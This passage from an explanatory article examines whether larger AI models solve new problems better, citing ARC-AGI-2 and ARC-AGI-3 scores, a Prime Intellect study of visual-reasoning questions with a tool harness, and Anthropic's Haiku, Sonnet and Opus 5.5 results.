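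The organisers' other competition shows the same thing. Faisal reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a single year. All the systems had to run offline.

A study by the AI company Prime Intellect is the most direct test of what size adds. According to *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架* (杨, 2026), the researchers put 2,000 questions about pictures, many requiring several steps of reasoning, to models with between 4 billion and 397 billion parameters. Larger models were right more often on a single attempt, but they were about as likely as the small ones to be right at least once in eight attempts.

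A model with a hundred times the parameters gave right answers more reliably, but it solved hardly any questions that the small one could not. Lucky guesses may have raised the small models' scores, since they had eight chances at each question. The researchers then added a harness with tools to crop, enlarge and measure parts of the picture. With it, the Qwen models solved more of the questions at least once in eight attempts, but their success rate on a single attempt did not improve. GPT-6 Luna improved on both measures when it had enough time to reason. At its highest reasoning setting, its score rose from 57.1% to 63.5% on one attempt and from 75.4% to 82.4% on eight.

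This result comes from one benchmark of questions about pictures and may not carry over to mathematics. A large gain in reliability on short questions could also let a model answer long ones it couldn't before, because small error rates add up over many steps.

The best evidence that size helps on new problems comes from comparing models that one company released at about the same time. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but it sells Haiku as its small model, Sonnet as its middle one and Opus as a large one. It released version 5.5 of all three within about two weeks in the autumn of 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, Haiku scored 61.3%, Sonnet 83.9% and Opus 93.3%. The scores rose with size, although Anthropic may also have trained the larger models more heavily.

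On ARC-AGI-3, Haiku scored 2.8% and Sonnet 72.4%. The larger model scored higher again, but a buyer would have expected a gap of about 20 points from the two models' ARC-AGI-2 scores, and could not have predicted that Haiku would barely be able to play just from knowing which model was larger.
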